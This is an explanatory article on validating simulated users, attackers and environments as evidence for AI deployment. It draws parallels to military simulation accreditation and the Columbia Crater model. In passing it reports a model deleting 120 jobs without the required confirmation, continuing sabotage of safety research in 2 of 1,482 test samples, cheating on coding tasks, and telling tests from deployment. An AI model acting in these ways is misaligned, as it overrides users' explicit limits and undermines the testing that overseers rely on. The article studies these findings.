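# Simulated users, attackers and environments as evidence that an AI system is safe to deploy

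## What is simulated in AI safety tests, and what is it meant to show?

In simulation-based safety testing, developers and outside examiners judge an AI system by how it behaves with programs that imitate the people who will use it or try to abuse it, and the software or physical surroundings in which it will act. Most of the systems tested this way run on large language models, which are programs that are trained on text and can hold a conversation and operate other software. These simulators are now often language models too.

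One widely used example is τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test of customer-service agents that the software company Sierra released in June 2024. In one of its airline tasks, a language model works from a short written brief to play a customer who wants to change a flight. The agent has the airline's policy and tools for looking up, booking and cancelling reservations in a mock database. It looks up the ticket and finds a basic-economy fare. The policy forbids the agent to change this fare but allows it to cancel within 24 hours of booking. The agent offers to cancel and rebook, the customer accepts just the cancellation, and the agent cancels the booking. A program then scores the result. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and its messages contain all the information the task requires. The original set has 115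 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 version of the test, adds telephone callers who have accents, often interrupt and have street noise in the background. Sierra reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecoms tasks. Following the rules while completing a task is only one part of safety, though. Some of the customers in τ-bench ask for refunds that the policy forbids, but they are not attackers.

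### The parts of a simulated test

The *system under test* is the AI system whose safety is being evaluated, such as the customer-service agent in τ-bench. Up to four automated parts surround it, and each replaces something real for different reasons.

A *simulated user* is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the person talking to the system under test, such as the model that types the airline customer's messages. Cost and speed are the main reasons for using one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) needed 451 participants to play the customer across τ-bench's 165 tasks (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). Simulated users also make a test repeatable. Sierra notes that a simulated telephone call doesn't have to run in real time, so testers can use a strong model as the caller, control exactly when it interrupts, and reproduce the run.

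A *simulated attacker* is a program that plays someone trying to make the system under test cause harm, such as a model that poses as airline security staff to obtain a passenger's address. Developers use simulated attackers because they cannot predict when real attacks will happen, and waiting for them would expose real people to harm.

A *simulated environment* is the mock tools, networks, files or physical world in which the system under test acts, such as the airline's reservation database. The strongest reason to simulate an environment is the harm that a live test could do. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) points out that a supervised field trial exposes real operating conditions "at the cost of direct harm and privacy risks". Some environments are ordinary code, which updates a record the same way every time. In others, a language model makes up each tool's reply.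 *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such text simulators, notes that language models produce free-form text easily but that this text does little to keep the simulated world consistent, while executable code enforces its constraints.

The *scorer* is the program that turns a finished run into a result. In τ-bench, for example, it compares databases. The scorer replaces a human reader, or the real consequences that would otherwise show whether the system had done well. When no single end state is correct, testers commonly use another language model, called the "judge", as the scorer.

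All four parts appear in the automated audit described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model in July 2026. An "investigator" model writes the user's messages, sometimes as an ordinary user and sometimes as one trying to misuse the system. It can invent tools and their results, or connect the system under test to real tools on an isolated computer, and it can rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores every transcript on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic ran about 3,200 of these sessions for each model, using about 1,600 scenario descriptions. Few organisations could run that many with human testers. Anthropic launched Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Petri* announcement, the tool lets a researcher test a guess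 about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work.

### Terms for judging a simulator

The terms below apply to the simulator, not the AI system. Engineering bodies have official definitions for several of them, and the wording of those definitions has consequences, but the plain meanings are enough to start with. The examples are invented and use the same airline.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
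|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The stated decision or question for which someone will use the simulation's results | The airline must decide whether the agent may cancel bookings without a human check. |
| Referent | The body of knowledge or data about the real thing against which testers compare the simulation | The airline holds a year of recorded chats between customers and staff. |
| Verification | Checking that a simulator does what its design and specification say | A tester confirms that a cancellation changes the right record in the mock database. |
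| Validation | Determining how accurately a simulator represents the real world for its intended use | A tester compares how often simulated and real customers forget their booking number. |
| Domain of validation | The range of conditions in which someone has compared the simulator with reality | The airline has compared typed chats in English, so telephone calls lie outside the domain. |
| Accreditation | The official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose | The airline's safety board accepts the simulator as evidence about cancellations. |
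| Paired trial | The same scenario run both in simulation and in reality, so that testers can compare the outcomes | The agent handles one rebooking request twice, with a simulated customer and with a real one. |
| Sim-to-real gap | The difference between what happens in simulation and what happens in the real setting | The agent completes 90% of requests from simulated customers and 75% from real ones. |
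| Evaluation awareness | The system under test recognising, or suspecting, that it is being tested | The agent remarks in its reasoning that a passenger named John Doe is probably fictional. |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | The airline sets out why the agent may cancel bookings alone and which test supports each point. |

The non-simulated side of a paired trial is often only partly real. Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with paid volunteers who acted out a written brief, and the airline and its database stayed fictional. Their comparison isolates the effect of the simulated user but does not measure the effect of the mock airline.

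### Four claims of rising strength

People cite simulated results in support of four different claims:

1. The system can fail in this way.
2. System A fails less often than system B.
3. The system will fail at about this rate in use.
4. The system will not fail in use.

A simulation may be good enough to support one of these claims and useless for another, so it makes little sense to call a simulator "valid" without saying for which claim.

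A single run can show that a failure is possible. In a transcript Anthropic published from its audit, Claude Opus 5 was reminded that any deletion needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. It reasoned that an earlier instruction to "clean up the batch" was enough confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs. A crude simulator is enough to show that such a failure is possible, provided that the situation could arise in reality and that the failure was not caused by something absurd in the mock tools. However, a crude simulator in which nothing goes wrong is poor evidence that the system cannot fail.

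A simulator can support a comparison between two systems only if its faults don't favour one of them. Anthropic describes its audit scores as "valuable primarily for comparing between models", because their absolute values depend on which scenarios the testers happened to write. Singh and colleagues describe a way to check such comparisons in robotics. In this method, called SIMPLER, researchers run several robot-control programs on paired real and simulated tasks and see whether the programs rank in the same order in both. Agreement supports the ranking for similar tasks, but it doesn't show whether any of the robots is safe near people.

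A ranking can also come out wrong when the simulator gets every single conversation right. Suppose that customers send either clear or confused requests, that 10% of simulated customers are confused, and that 40% of real ones are. The overall failure rate is the sum, over the kinds of request, of each kind's share multiplied by the failure rate on that kind:

$$R = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$ and $f_k$ is the system's failure rate on them. With invented failure rates for two agents, the sums are these:

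| | Clear requests | Confused requests | Overall, simulated mix | Overall, real mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 20% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Agent B | 3% | 8% | 3.5% | 5.0% |

Agent A looks safer in the simulation but is the worse choice in actual use. The simulator reproduced all four failure rates exactly, and its only error was the mix of requests. Without a realistic mix, a comparison is reliable only if one system does better on every kind of request.

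A claim about a system's overall failure rate requires roughly correct figures for both how often it fails on each kind of request and what share of requests each kind makes up. For a real product, a developer can estimate those shares from an earlier model's traffic but cannot observe them before release.

The last claim, that the system will not fail in use, requires a failure rate of zero on every kind of request anyone will make, including kinds no tester thought of. No finite set of simulated runs can show this. Developers rarely state the claim, but readers may easily infer it from statements such as "we observed no failures in testing".

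### From a simulated result to a claim about deployment

Singh and colleagues propose that testers write two separate statements. The first is that the system showed a certain property in a certain sandbox over a certain set of runs. The second is about deployment, and the first supports it only as far as the assumptions linking them are justified. For tests with simulated people and tools, those assumptions are that the simulator ran correctly, that it represents the real setting, that the system behaved in it as it would in the real setting, and that the testers made enough runs.

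**The simulator ran correctly.** This step holds if the recorded result is true of the simulated world. Bugs, wrong answer keys and careless scoring rules break it, and τ-bench has had several such faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. When a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids, the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that never answers passes. The code compared the databases as intended, but a pass did not mean that the agent had refused the refund. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline set lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys with the wrong passenger details, keys that require cancellations the policy forbids, and past dates that make the requested action impossible.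 An agent that follows the policy can fail such a task. Sierra says that its 2026 version includes corrections from outside audits.

Even with accurate scoring, a test can mislead if the simulator does not represent the real setting. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users were more cooperative than people, which raised the agent's success rate above what it achieved with human customers. Test conditions alone can also change the score. In Sierra's voice tests, agents from three providers completed between 31% and 51% of tasks when the simulated callers spoke on a clean line and did not interrupt, and between 26% and 38% once Sierra added realistic noise and turn-taking. Both ranges come from simulation, so neither is the success rate on real calls, but a developer who had tested only on the clean line would have overestimated the product.

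**The system behaved as it would in the real setting.** A language model may act differently if it believes the customer is simulated, so evaluation awareness can undermine this step even when the simulated task closely matches a real one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose findings Anthropic reprinted in the Opus 5 system card, asked the model to tell records of real deployment from synthetic reproductions of them, and it chose correctly 95% of the time. The institute concluded that it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests was representative of deployment. This finding does not establish that the model notices a test without being asked, or that it acts on what it notices. There is also some evidence that a more convincing test need not change the result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid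 and Roger (2026) gave the auditing model real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which the tested models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the transcripts were still recognisable as tests.

The same step also fails when the tested system is not the one that customers get. The institute tested a pre-release version of Opus 5 without the product's external safety filters. Anthropic also ran its main audit without them, then ran about 1,000 sessions per model with them switched on. Some scores got slightly worse, because the filters redirect some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which behaves less well on several of the measures.

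**Testers need enough runs to catch rare failures.** If a system fails once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 simulated conversations will show no failures about nine times in ten. A product with a million conversations a day would have about a hundred such failures daily. When the institute tested whether Opus 5 would continue sabotage of safety research that was already under way, it actively did so in 2 of 1,482 samples, too few cases to estimate the rate precisely. Variety matters as much as number, because testers learn little about situations nobody wrote down by running the same scenario again. Anthropic's 3,200 sessions came from running about 1,600 scenario descriptions twice each. When the company had another of its models review a draft of the assessment, the review identified limited coverage of settings in which the system directs other AI agents, a gap that more sessions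 from the same list would not have filled.

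## How does checking a simulator's code differ from showing it is fit for purpose?

A simulator that runs exactly as its builders intended passes verification, but it can still fail validation if it is a poor guide to the real world. Reviewing its code can catch a wrong calculation but not a difference between how simulated and real customers behave.

### The official definitions

*DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction that applies across the US Department of Defense, defines verification as determining that a simulation and its data accurately represent "the developer's conceptual description and specifications". It defines validation as determining "the degree to which" they accurately represent the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use".

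To verify a simulator, a tester compares it with documents the developer wrote, which doesn't require observing any real customers. To validate it, the tester also needs a referent, such as records of real chats. Verification shows whether the simulator meets each written requirement, while validation measures how accurate it is, and someone must then decide whether it is accurate enough. In the department, an accreditation authority makes that decision.

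The department defines a "specific intended use" as a detailed statement of the class of problem, how the simulation will be applied and the kind of output. For the airline in the earlier examples, it might read: "We will run 2,000 typed chats with randomly chosen customer types to decide whether the agent may cancel bookings without a human check, and we will report the percentage of cancellations that the customer did not authorise." Testers then need real data that suit this use. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives the simpler example of planners who use a traffic model to decide where to build roads. They should check the model against data from rush hour rather than from a quiet Sunday morning.

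### A refund that fails both ways

Suppose a customer is due a $180 refund and the agent pays it. The mock database stores the amount as "180", but the answer key has "180.00". The scoring program compares them as text and marks the refund wrong. This is a verification failure, because a correct refund should pass under the specification. A programmer can find the fault with one test case and fix it without knowing anything about airline customers.

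Now suppose that the scorer works and the simulated customer has no bugs. Its specification describes a traveller who wants a refund and answers the agent's questions, and the program follows that specification in every run. Out of 100 chats, 95 end in a correct refund, but in 30 of those the agent asks for the booking number three times, and the simulated customer supplies it each time. If half of real customers would give up before the third answer, 15 of those 30 refunds would not happen and the real figure would be 80. This is a validation failure. The code does what the developer specified, so inspecting it would not reveal the problem, and the airline has to observe real customers.

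How much the missing impatience matters depends on the intended use. It may not matter if the airline only wants to know whether the agent pays the right amount, but the simulator's estimate is wrong by 15 percentage points if the airline wants to know what share of customers will get their money.

### Sargent's four activities

In *Verification and validation of simulation models* (2013), Robert Sargent, a simulation researcher at Syracuse University, divides the work more finely into four activities. Each would catch different faults in a test with simulated users.

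In *conceptual model validation*, reviewers check the description of the real thing that the program will implement. They check that its theories and assumptions are correct and that it is reasonable for the purpose. For a simulated airline customer, the description would be a written account of who contacts the airline, what they know and when they give up. Staff who deal with real customers could review it and would probably notice if it left out customers losing patience. Testers can also use data to check individual assumptions, such as the assumption that each repeated question makes people more likely to leave.

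*Computerized model verification* checks that the program implements this description correctly. A tester might follow one simulated customer through a run to confirm that it withholds its booking number until the agent asks and that its messages arrive complete.

In *operational validation*, testers compare the simulator's output with real outcomes across the conditions in which they mean to use it. The airline would compare how often simulated and real customers abandon a chat, separately for refunds, rebookings and complaints. Sargent advises setting the acceptable range of accuracy before building the model, or very early on. He also warns about the "model user's risk", the probability of accepting an invalid model. Finding no significant difference from a handful of real chats does little to reduce this risk, because such a small sample could easily miss a large difference.

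*Data validity* means that the data used to build and check the model are adequate and correct. A year of recorded chats may leave out customers who gave up on the chat and telephoned instead. A simulated customer that matched those records would seem accurate but be more patient than real customers are. According to Sargent, data problems are often why attempts at validation fail.

A simulated test also has several parts, and checking each one alone is not enough. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* that tolerable errors in individual models can add up to an intolerable error in the assembled simulation. Parts that are reasonable on their own can also be incompatible. For example, if a simulated customer asks to fly "next Friday" but the mock database only holds flights for one fixed week in the past, the request is impossible to meet.

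More fundamentally, operational validation needs a real system to observe. Without one, Sargent says, testers usually cannot reach a very high degree of confidence, and they have to rely on exploring the model's behaviour, expert opinion and comparison with other models. A developer whose product has no users yet is partly in this position.

### The Crater model and the loss of Columbia

A model may be valid under some conditions and invalid under others. When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

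According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers had tested the Crater equation only with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, because they did not believe larger debris could ever hit the shuttle. The Columbia analysis put the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest volume tested. The foam's speed, density and ratio of length to diameter were within the equation's stated limits, but its diameter was 6 inches and the limit was 2. The equation still gave an answer because, other things being equal, it makes depth proportional to diameter for foam of any size.

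Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile, which suggested a possible burn-through on re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because they regarded Crater as "conservative". Its equation left out the tile's stronger bottom layer, and it had overpredicted damage in earlier tests. But those tests used small debris, and nobody had shown that Crater would also overpredict damage from a piece 400 times larger. The Board concluded that Crater's precision outside its validated limits was unknown.

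The wing's leading edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. For this material the team used a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with small pieces of ice. According to the formula, debris would penetrate at impact angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. The analysts judged that the foam would not penetrate even at that angle, because foam is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analyzed damage to the leading edge any further.

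Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. In findings that Spaceflight Now published, the Board found that the foam critically damaged the leading edge of the left wing. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that a 0.76 kg piece of foam punched a hole about 400 mm square in a leading-edge panel during a test that July.

A flawless code review of Crater would have prevented none of this. Crater's limits were measurable, so an engineer could see that 6 inches exceeded the limit of 2. It is harder to tell when a simulated conversation falls outside the conditions for which the simulator was validated. Language and type of request are easy to record, but there is no agreed scale for how distressed or confused a customer is, and a simulated customer will reply fluently whether or not the conversation is within those conditions.

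### Measuring the simulator's error

Where real data do exist, testers can put a figure on the error. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) sets out a method for simulations of flowing fluids and heat. Testers measure in an experiment the same quantity that they simulated, and subtract:

$$E = S - D$$

Here $S$ is the simulated value and $D$ is the measured one. The difference $E$ is not yet the model's error, because it also contains errors from other sources:

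$$E = \delta_{model} + \delta_{num} + \delta_{input} - \delta_D$$

The term $\delta_{model}$ is the error that testers want to know, which comes from the model's own equations and assumptions. The others come from approximate calculation, inaccurate inputs and imperfect measurement. Testers cannot observe these errors directly, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be. If the errors are independent, their standard uncertainties combine into the validation uncertainty:

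$$u = \sqrt{u_{num}^2 + u_{input}^2 + u_D^2}$$

In an invented radiator example, uncertainties of 1, 2 and 2 watts give $u = \sqrt{1 + 4 + 4} = 3$ watts. If the simulation gives 112 watts and the experiment 100, $E$ is 12 watts, or four times $u$. The other errors cannot plausibly explain that gap, so the model's own error must be near 12 watts. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the model's error is $E \pm 2u$, or 6 to 18 watts.

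If the simulation gives 102 watts instead, $E$ is 2, which is smaller than $u$. The interval then runs from −4 to 8 watts, so testers cannot tell the model's error from zero, but it could be as large as 8 watts.

A poor experiment can therefore make a bad model look acceptable. The standard was not written for simulated people, but the same arithmetic illustrates the problem. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds in 95% of 400 simulated chats and 80% of 100 real ones. The uncertainty from chance variation is about 1.1 percentage points for the simulated rate and 4 for the real one. If uncertainty about the mix of requests is 2 points, the combined uncertainty $u$ is about 4.6. The simulator then overstates the agent's success by between 6 and 24 points. With only 10 real chats and the same percentages, $u$ rises to about 13 and the interval runs from roughly −11 to 41. The airline could then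 report no significant difference only because it had collected so little data.

Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the standard's method is meant to estimate a model's accuracy, whether or not that accuracy meets anyone's requirements. It therefore does not produce a pass or a fail. A radiator model that is wrong by 12 watts may be good enough for a room heater with 50 watts to spare, but even a model with no detectable error may be too uncertain for equipment that can tolerate only 1 watt.

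### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Some scientists object to the word "validation" altogether. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. Their examples were models of groundwater and nuclear-waste sites, but they thought the same was no doubt true of many AI models.

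They used "verify" to mean "show to be true", which is much more than checking a program against its specification. They accepted that people can verify an algorithm or a piece of mathematics, because it is a closed system and nothing outside it can change the answer. A groundwater model is open because it depends on rock properties that scientists have measured in only a few places, and on assumptions that may not hold at another site.

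Matching the data does not solve this problem, because a model can match the data without being true. Different models can produce the same output, and two wrong assumptions can cancel out. For example, simulated customers who are too patient and too vague about what they want might reproduce the real refund rate exactly. If the airline then changed the agent to ask fewer questions, the customers' patience would matter less and the simulation would start to understate the agent's success.

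Oreskes and colleagues also criticised the common practice of fitting a model to half of the data and then checking it against the other half. The check usually fails, and the modellers adjust the model again, so the second half of the data becomes part of the tuning. Anyone who keeps rewriting a simulated customer's prompt until it matches the recorded chats has the same problem. Even if a model matches past data that wasn't used to tune it, the match may not last. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that checked earlier models' forecasts against what later happened, and none of the models had predicted accurately.

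The usual reply is that validation was never meant to prove a model true. The Department of Defense defines it as a matter of degree, relative to a stated use, and Sargent says testing should continue until there is sufficient confidence in the model for its intended application. Oreskes and colleagues accept much of this. They also call confirmation "a matter of degree" and think a model is more probably sound the more often it matches observations and the more varied those observations are, so to that extent the dispute is about whether to call the process validation or confirmation.

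Oreskes and colleagues had a stronger objection to the reply that a model need only be adequate for its purpose. Somebody has to decide what counts as adequate, and modellers may be tempted to relax the criterion until their model passes. Sargent's advice to set the required accuracy in advance helps, but it does not ensure that the requirement is strict enough for the danger involved. Oreskes and colleagues also feared that the public would take "validated" to mean "true". Judging a model by its purpose defeats the claim that validation is impossible, but people could still misread the word. Rather than call its simulated customers "validated", the airline would do better to report that they overstated the agent's success by 6 to 24 points on typed refund requests in English.

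### A prompt is not a full specification

Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify a physical simulation's code with a high degree of confidence, and that the major bottleneck is validation, or showing that the simulation is fit for purpose. When a language model plays a person, verification is also weak.

Developers typically describe a simulated customer in a prompt, which might include which booking the customer wants to cancel and an instruction not to give the booking number until the agent asks. Testers can read the transcripts and count how often the customer breaks these instructions. But a short prompt may not cover how soon the customer gets angry, whether they misremember the date or whether they accept the first refusal. Those behaviours come from the language model's training. Testers have no specification to check them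 against, so a customer with endless patience passes every check.

Conceptual model validation is also harder when the simulator is a language model. In a 2015 paper, Sargent described a simulation model as structural, meaning that it contains the logical and causal relationships of the real system, and distinguished it from models developed purely from data, such as regressions. A language model is much closer to a regression in this respect. Reviewers can read its prompt but cannot extract a theory of customer behaviour from its billions of numerical parameters.

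Developers can reduce the part of a simulator that has no specification. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI companies, regulators and funders. Language models made the strategic decisions, while fixed rules handled scoring, consumers and the workings of the market. They drew on Sargent's framework to test the simulation, but still call validating such simulations an open problem and treat their results as hypotheses rather than predictions.

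The airline could similarly write code that ends the chat when the agent asks the same question a third time. Testers could verify that rule, but they would still need real chats to learn whether three is the right number. Each added rule also reduces the advantage of using a language model, which is that it can produce behaviour nobody thought to specify.

If the supplier replaces the language model behind the simulated customer, the prompt stays the same and every check against it may pass again, even though the simulated customer now behaves more patiently or honestly. Sargent holds that any change to a simulation model requires new verification and validation, so the airline would have to repeat its comparison with real customers after each update.

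## How do armed forces decide that a simulation may count as evidence?

Armed forces rarely have enough enemy missiles, test ranges or money to try a new weapon in every situation it may face. The US military therefore counts simulated results in a weapon's official evaluation, but only after the simulation has been accredited. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 requires any simulation that supports the department's decisions to be verified and validated throughout its life, and accredited for a specific intended use. The amount of work can vary with the importance of the decision and the risk of relying on the simulation.

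The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.102) sets more detailed rules for replacing live data with simulated results in operational and live-fire tests. Operational tests examine whether military users can carry out their missions with a weapon in realistic conditions, while live-fire tests examine how well the weapon survives hits and destroys targets. Testers may, for example, simulate enemy weapons they cannot obtain, or battles too large or dangerous to stage. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and replaced three earlier memoranda.

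### The steps before a result counts

Suppose that a navy wants to use a simulator to estimate how often a new missile hits its target. The process runs as follows:

1. Testers state the intended use. They might write that the simulator will estimate the share of missiles that hit a moving ship, to support a decision on buying the missile.
2. The accreditation authority writes an accreditation plan at the start. The plan sets acceptability criteria, including how much uncertainty in the results the authority will accept.
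3. The simulator's manager plans the comparison with reality. This plan lists the outputs to compare, the ranges of speed, weather and distance to cover, and the live firings needed. It also names any conditions that nobody will vary but that could change the result.
4. The manager's team verifies the simulator against its specification.
5. The team validates the simulator by comparing its output with the live firings.
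6. The accreditation authority checks the evidence against its criteria and decides whether to accredit the simulator.
7. Testers make the "runs for record", which are the simulated firings whose results go into the official evaluation.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, and the director's office goes by the same abbreviation. The director keeps an oversight list of weapons. For weapons on the list, simulations must be accredited before the runs for record unless the director grants a waiver.

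This order matches Sargent's advice to fix the required accuracy in advance. But the Manual sets no general pass mark, so the authority can still choose a lenient standard.

Accreditation covers only the stated use and the conditions in which the team validated the simulator. DOT&E's older guidance, *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, gives the example of a weapon model that leaves out enemy countermeasures. The accreditation should record that omission, and anyone who wants to use the model for something else must get it accredited again. Under a rule like this, NASA's engineers would have had to justify the Crater equation anew before relying on it for Columbia.

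### How much live data is enough?

According to the Manual, validation needs both "the right data and enough data". The right data come from live trials that match the conditions of the simulated runs and cover as much of the weapon's intended range of use as possible. Testers use a power analysis to decide how many trials are enough. It estimates the smallest sample likely to reveal an error of a given size.

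For a hit rate, a standard approximation is:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of live firings, $p_0$ is the hit rate the simulator predicts and $p_1$ is the true hit rate. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the simulator predicts 80% hits, testers need about 36 live firings when the true rate is 60% and about 137 when it is 70%. With only 36 firings, a navy would miss the smaller error about two times in three.

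Testers may not validate a simulation with data they used to create, fit or train it. The Manual also tells teams to predict the result of each live test, compare the prediction with what happened and update the simulation. But once a team has used a test to correct the simulation, that test no longer counts as validation, so each round of corrections requires new live data.

DOT&E's older guidance warns against averaging validation results across different conditions. For example, if a simulator overstates the hit rate by 20 percentage points at long range and understates it by 20 at short range, its average error is zero even though it is badly wrong at both ranges.

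Some conditions often cannot be tested in a live trial. The Manual tells testers to plan their trials so that they extrapolate as little as possible. To extrapolate beyond the data, they may rely on physical law, more detailed models or expert review, or they may validate the parts of a simulation separately and then check the connections. They have to state the limitations of the results. A lack of live data "may prevent" accreditation for the untested conditions, which leaves the decision to the accreditation authority. Physical law is a good guide to how a missile flies through thinner air, but no comparable law predicts how an enemy commander will react to the missile.

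Every report must also estimate statistical and systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from random variation, and testers can reduce it with more runs. More runs do not reduce systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error, such as a simulated radar whose range is always 10% too long. The Manual requires figures for both even where no live data exist, but it allows "Fermi estimates", which are rough, educated guesses. Readers need to know how the team arrived at these guesses.

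### Who decides, and what they must write down

The organisation that has to rely on a simulation's results, not the people who built the simulation, decides whether those results count as evidence. For operational tests, this is an operational test agency, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC). For live-fire tests, it is a live-fire test organisation. These organisations have less reason than the developer to overlook faults.

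DOT&E provides a second check from outside the services. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons testing, including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Warren's office (2026) describes it as independent by law and reporting directly to the secretary and Congress. For weapons on the oversight list, the director approves the overall plan for using simulation and reviews the validation plans. The office then independently analyzes the validation and the runs for record, so it can decline to rely on a simulation that a test agency has accredited.

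The Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over validating simulated foreign forces, which means judging whether they are accurate. A fighter's developers seldom have a working enemy missile to check their model against, and a simulated enemy that is too easy to beat would make their aircraft look better. The test agency still decides whether to accredit the simulated enemy for a particular test.

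The weapon's programme manager, rather than any of these bodies, controls the supply of live data by assigning the money and scheduling the trials. A programme that is late or over budget can therefore leave the accreditation authority with too little evidence.

The process produces four main documents:

| Document | Who is responsible | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation plan | Test agency | Acceptability criteria, including acceptable uncertainty |
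| Verification and validation plan | Simulation manager | Intended use, assumptions, conditions to cover, live data to collect, statistical methods |
| Verification and validation report | Simulation manager | Results, uncertainty, limitations and the live data used |
| Accreditation report | Test agency | The decision, the criteria behind it and what the uncertainty means for the intended use |

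The military standard MIL-STD-3022 provides templates for this paperwork. The Instruction recommends them, and the Manual makes the standard's outline compulsory for verification and validation plans. The Instruction also requires the record to identify the version of the simulation, the sources and dates of the data, who did the work and who made the accreditation decision. Later users can then check whether they have the accredited version.

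### The F-35's missing test

The F-35, a stealth fighter which the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all fly, could not complete its operational tests through live flights alone. Host reported in *Pentagon delays F-35 full-rate production decision by 13 months* that the programme needed a simulator to test the aircraft against advanced threats that the Pentagon could not reproduce on a test range. This simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, connects cockpit simulators so that pilots can fly together in a virtual battle.

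Testers had to show that several models worked together. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the aircraft model, called "F-35-in-a-box", runs inside a simulated environment with its own threat models. If the aircraft's simulated sensors were too good or the enemy's simulated radar too weak, the F-35 would have an unrealistic advantage in detection and win too often.

The F-35 programme needed 64 trials in the simulator. They were due to finish in September 2020, according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Completes Joint Simulation Environment Testing*, but technical problems and the pandemic delayed them. In late 2022 the F-35 test team recommended what AFOTEC calls a "non-traditional" approach, in which the testers joined the verification and validation team and also took over management of the simulator programme. The committee overseeing the operational tests accredited the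 simulator on 1 September 2023. The trials took less than three weeks, and the team finished the last one on 21 September, three years late.

AFOTEC credits the new approach with speeding up accreditation. The approach also weakened the separation of roles, because the testers were now managing the simulator they had to judge and had a stake in finishing it. DOT&E still assessed the aircraft separately. But its February 2024 report is classified, and AFOTEC's announcement of the accreditation gave no figures for the simulator's accuracy, so outsiders cannot tell whether the faster process was sound.

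The Pentagon needed the trials to finish operational testing, and it was waiting for them before deciding on full-rate production. It had planned to decide in 2019 but did not approve full-rate production until March 2024. The requirement for accredited evidence delayed the official approval but did little to slow manufacturing, and the military bought and flew hundreds of aircraft before the evidence existed. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that more than 900 F-35s had been built by the time the trials ended, and later that Lockheed Martin had been building upwards of 100 a year since 2019.

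New aircraft software then required another round of accreditation. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E said the F-35 programme had begun integrating a simulated version of the newer software in August 2024 and planned to complete accreditation in fiscal 2026. Test trials with that version would therefore come about three years after the first set.

### Missile defence without accreditation

The Missile Defense Agency used simulations before they were accredited. The network of radars, interceptors and command software it is responsible for is too large and too dangerous to test as a whole with live missiles. So in ground tests, the agency connects models of these parts to a common computer framework and feeds in a model of the attacking missiles. The results help commanders decide, among other things, how many interceptors to fire at each incoming missile.

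*Missile Defense* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the US Missile Defense Agency had repeatedly delivered new capabilities since 2015 after testing them with models that nobody had accredited for operational assessment. The agency is exempt from most of the Pentagon's acquisition rules, but its own policy required accreditation. According to the responsible test agency, models that were not accredited when a capability was delivered were generally not accredited later.

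GAO gives three main reasons why the test agency could not accredit the models:

- **The evidence was missing or late.** The test agency wanted most of its data at least 60 days before each official ground test, and its officials said they had never received everything on time. The Missile Defense Agency replied that the data requirements had recently changed. GAO had found similar problems since 2009, well before the change.
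- **Some models were too optimistic or too simple.** When the test agency compared simulated and real tracking data in 2016, it found that some simulated radars performed better than the real ones. This led to an overestimate of how well the Aegis system, which fires interceptors from ships and land bases, could launch using data from a distant sensor. Other models left out the cloud of debris after an interception, which can make it hard to tell whether the incoming missile has been destroyed.
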